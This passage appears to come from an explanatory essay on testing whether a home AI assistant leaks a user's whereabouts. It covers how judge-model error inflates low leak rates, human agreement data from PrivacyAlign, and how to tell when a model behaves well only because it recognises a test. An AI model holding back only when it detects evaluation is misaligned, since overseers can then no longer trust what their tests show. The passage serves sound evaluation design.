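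Such a judge can badly distort a low leak rate. Suppose 40 of 1,000 replies leak, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of the leaks and 90% of the harmless replies. It flags 36 leaks and 96 harmless replies, so the measured leak rate is 13.2% when the true rate is 4%. The same judge would be far less misleading in a comparison between assistants that leak half the time.

People also disagree about whether a reply leaks sensitive information. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,516 assessments of agents' replies from 599 people. Two people assessing the same reply agreed 78.4% of the time on whether it leaked sensitive information, which is 0.558 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models that judged replies became more reliable when the researchers showed them people's assessments of other replies to the same request,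 along with the reasons for those assessments. Before the household test, the tester could ask a group of users which replies to the partner they would accept, and leave out the cases on which they were evenly split.

### A model that recognises the test

A model might hold back only because it detects the test. If the user switches off the camera and a stranger asks two minutes later whether she is home, the purpose is fairly obvious. Invented data can also reveal the test if the family's names are generic or the calendar contains only the one suspicious appointment. The tester can place the switch-off among weeks of ordinary events and use recordings from volunteers' homes. Replacement readings should come from the same season and day of the week so that the third condition doesn't stand out.

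Testers can run the same evenings twice, once with a note saying that this is a privacy test. This is better than searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about a test, because a model can react to something without mentioning it, as Claude did with users it recognised. If the observer scores 90% without the note and 52% with it, the model holds back mainly when told it is being tested. If the scores are the same, the model may be consistent, or it may have detected the test both times.

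Evidence from real use would help to distinguish between those explanations. A manufacturer could ask some users who have switched off their cameras to note each evening whether they were at home, and keep those notes from the assistant. An observer could then try to guess the answers from the assistant's ordinary behaviour. The sample would be smaller and the data messier than in a simulation, and the volunteers would have to give the researchers the same information they had withheld from the assistant.
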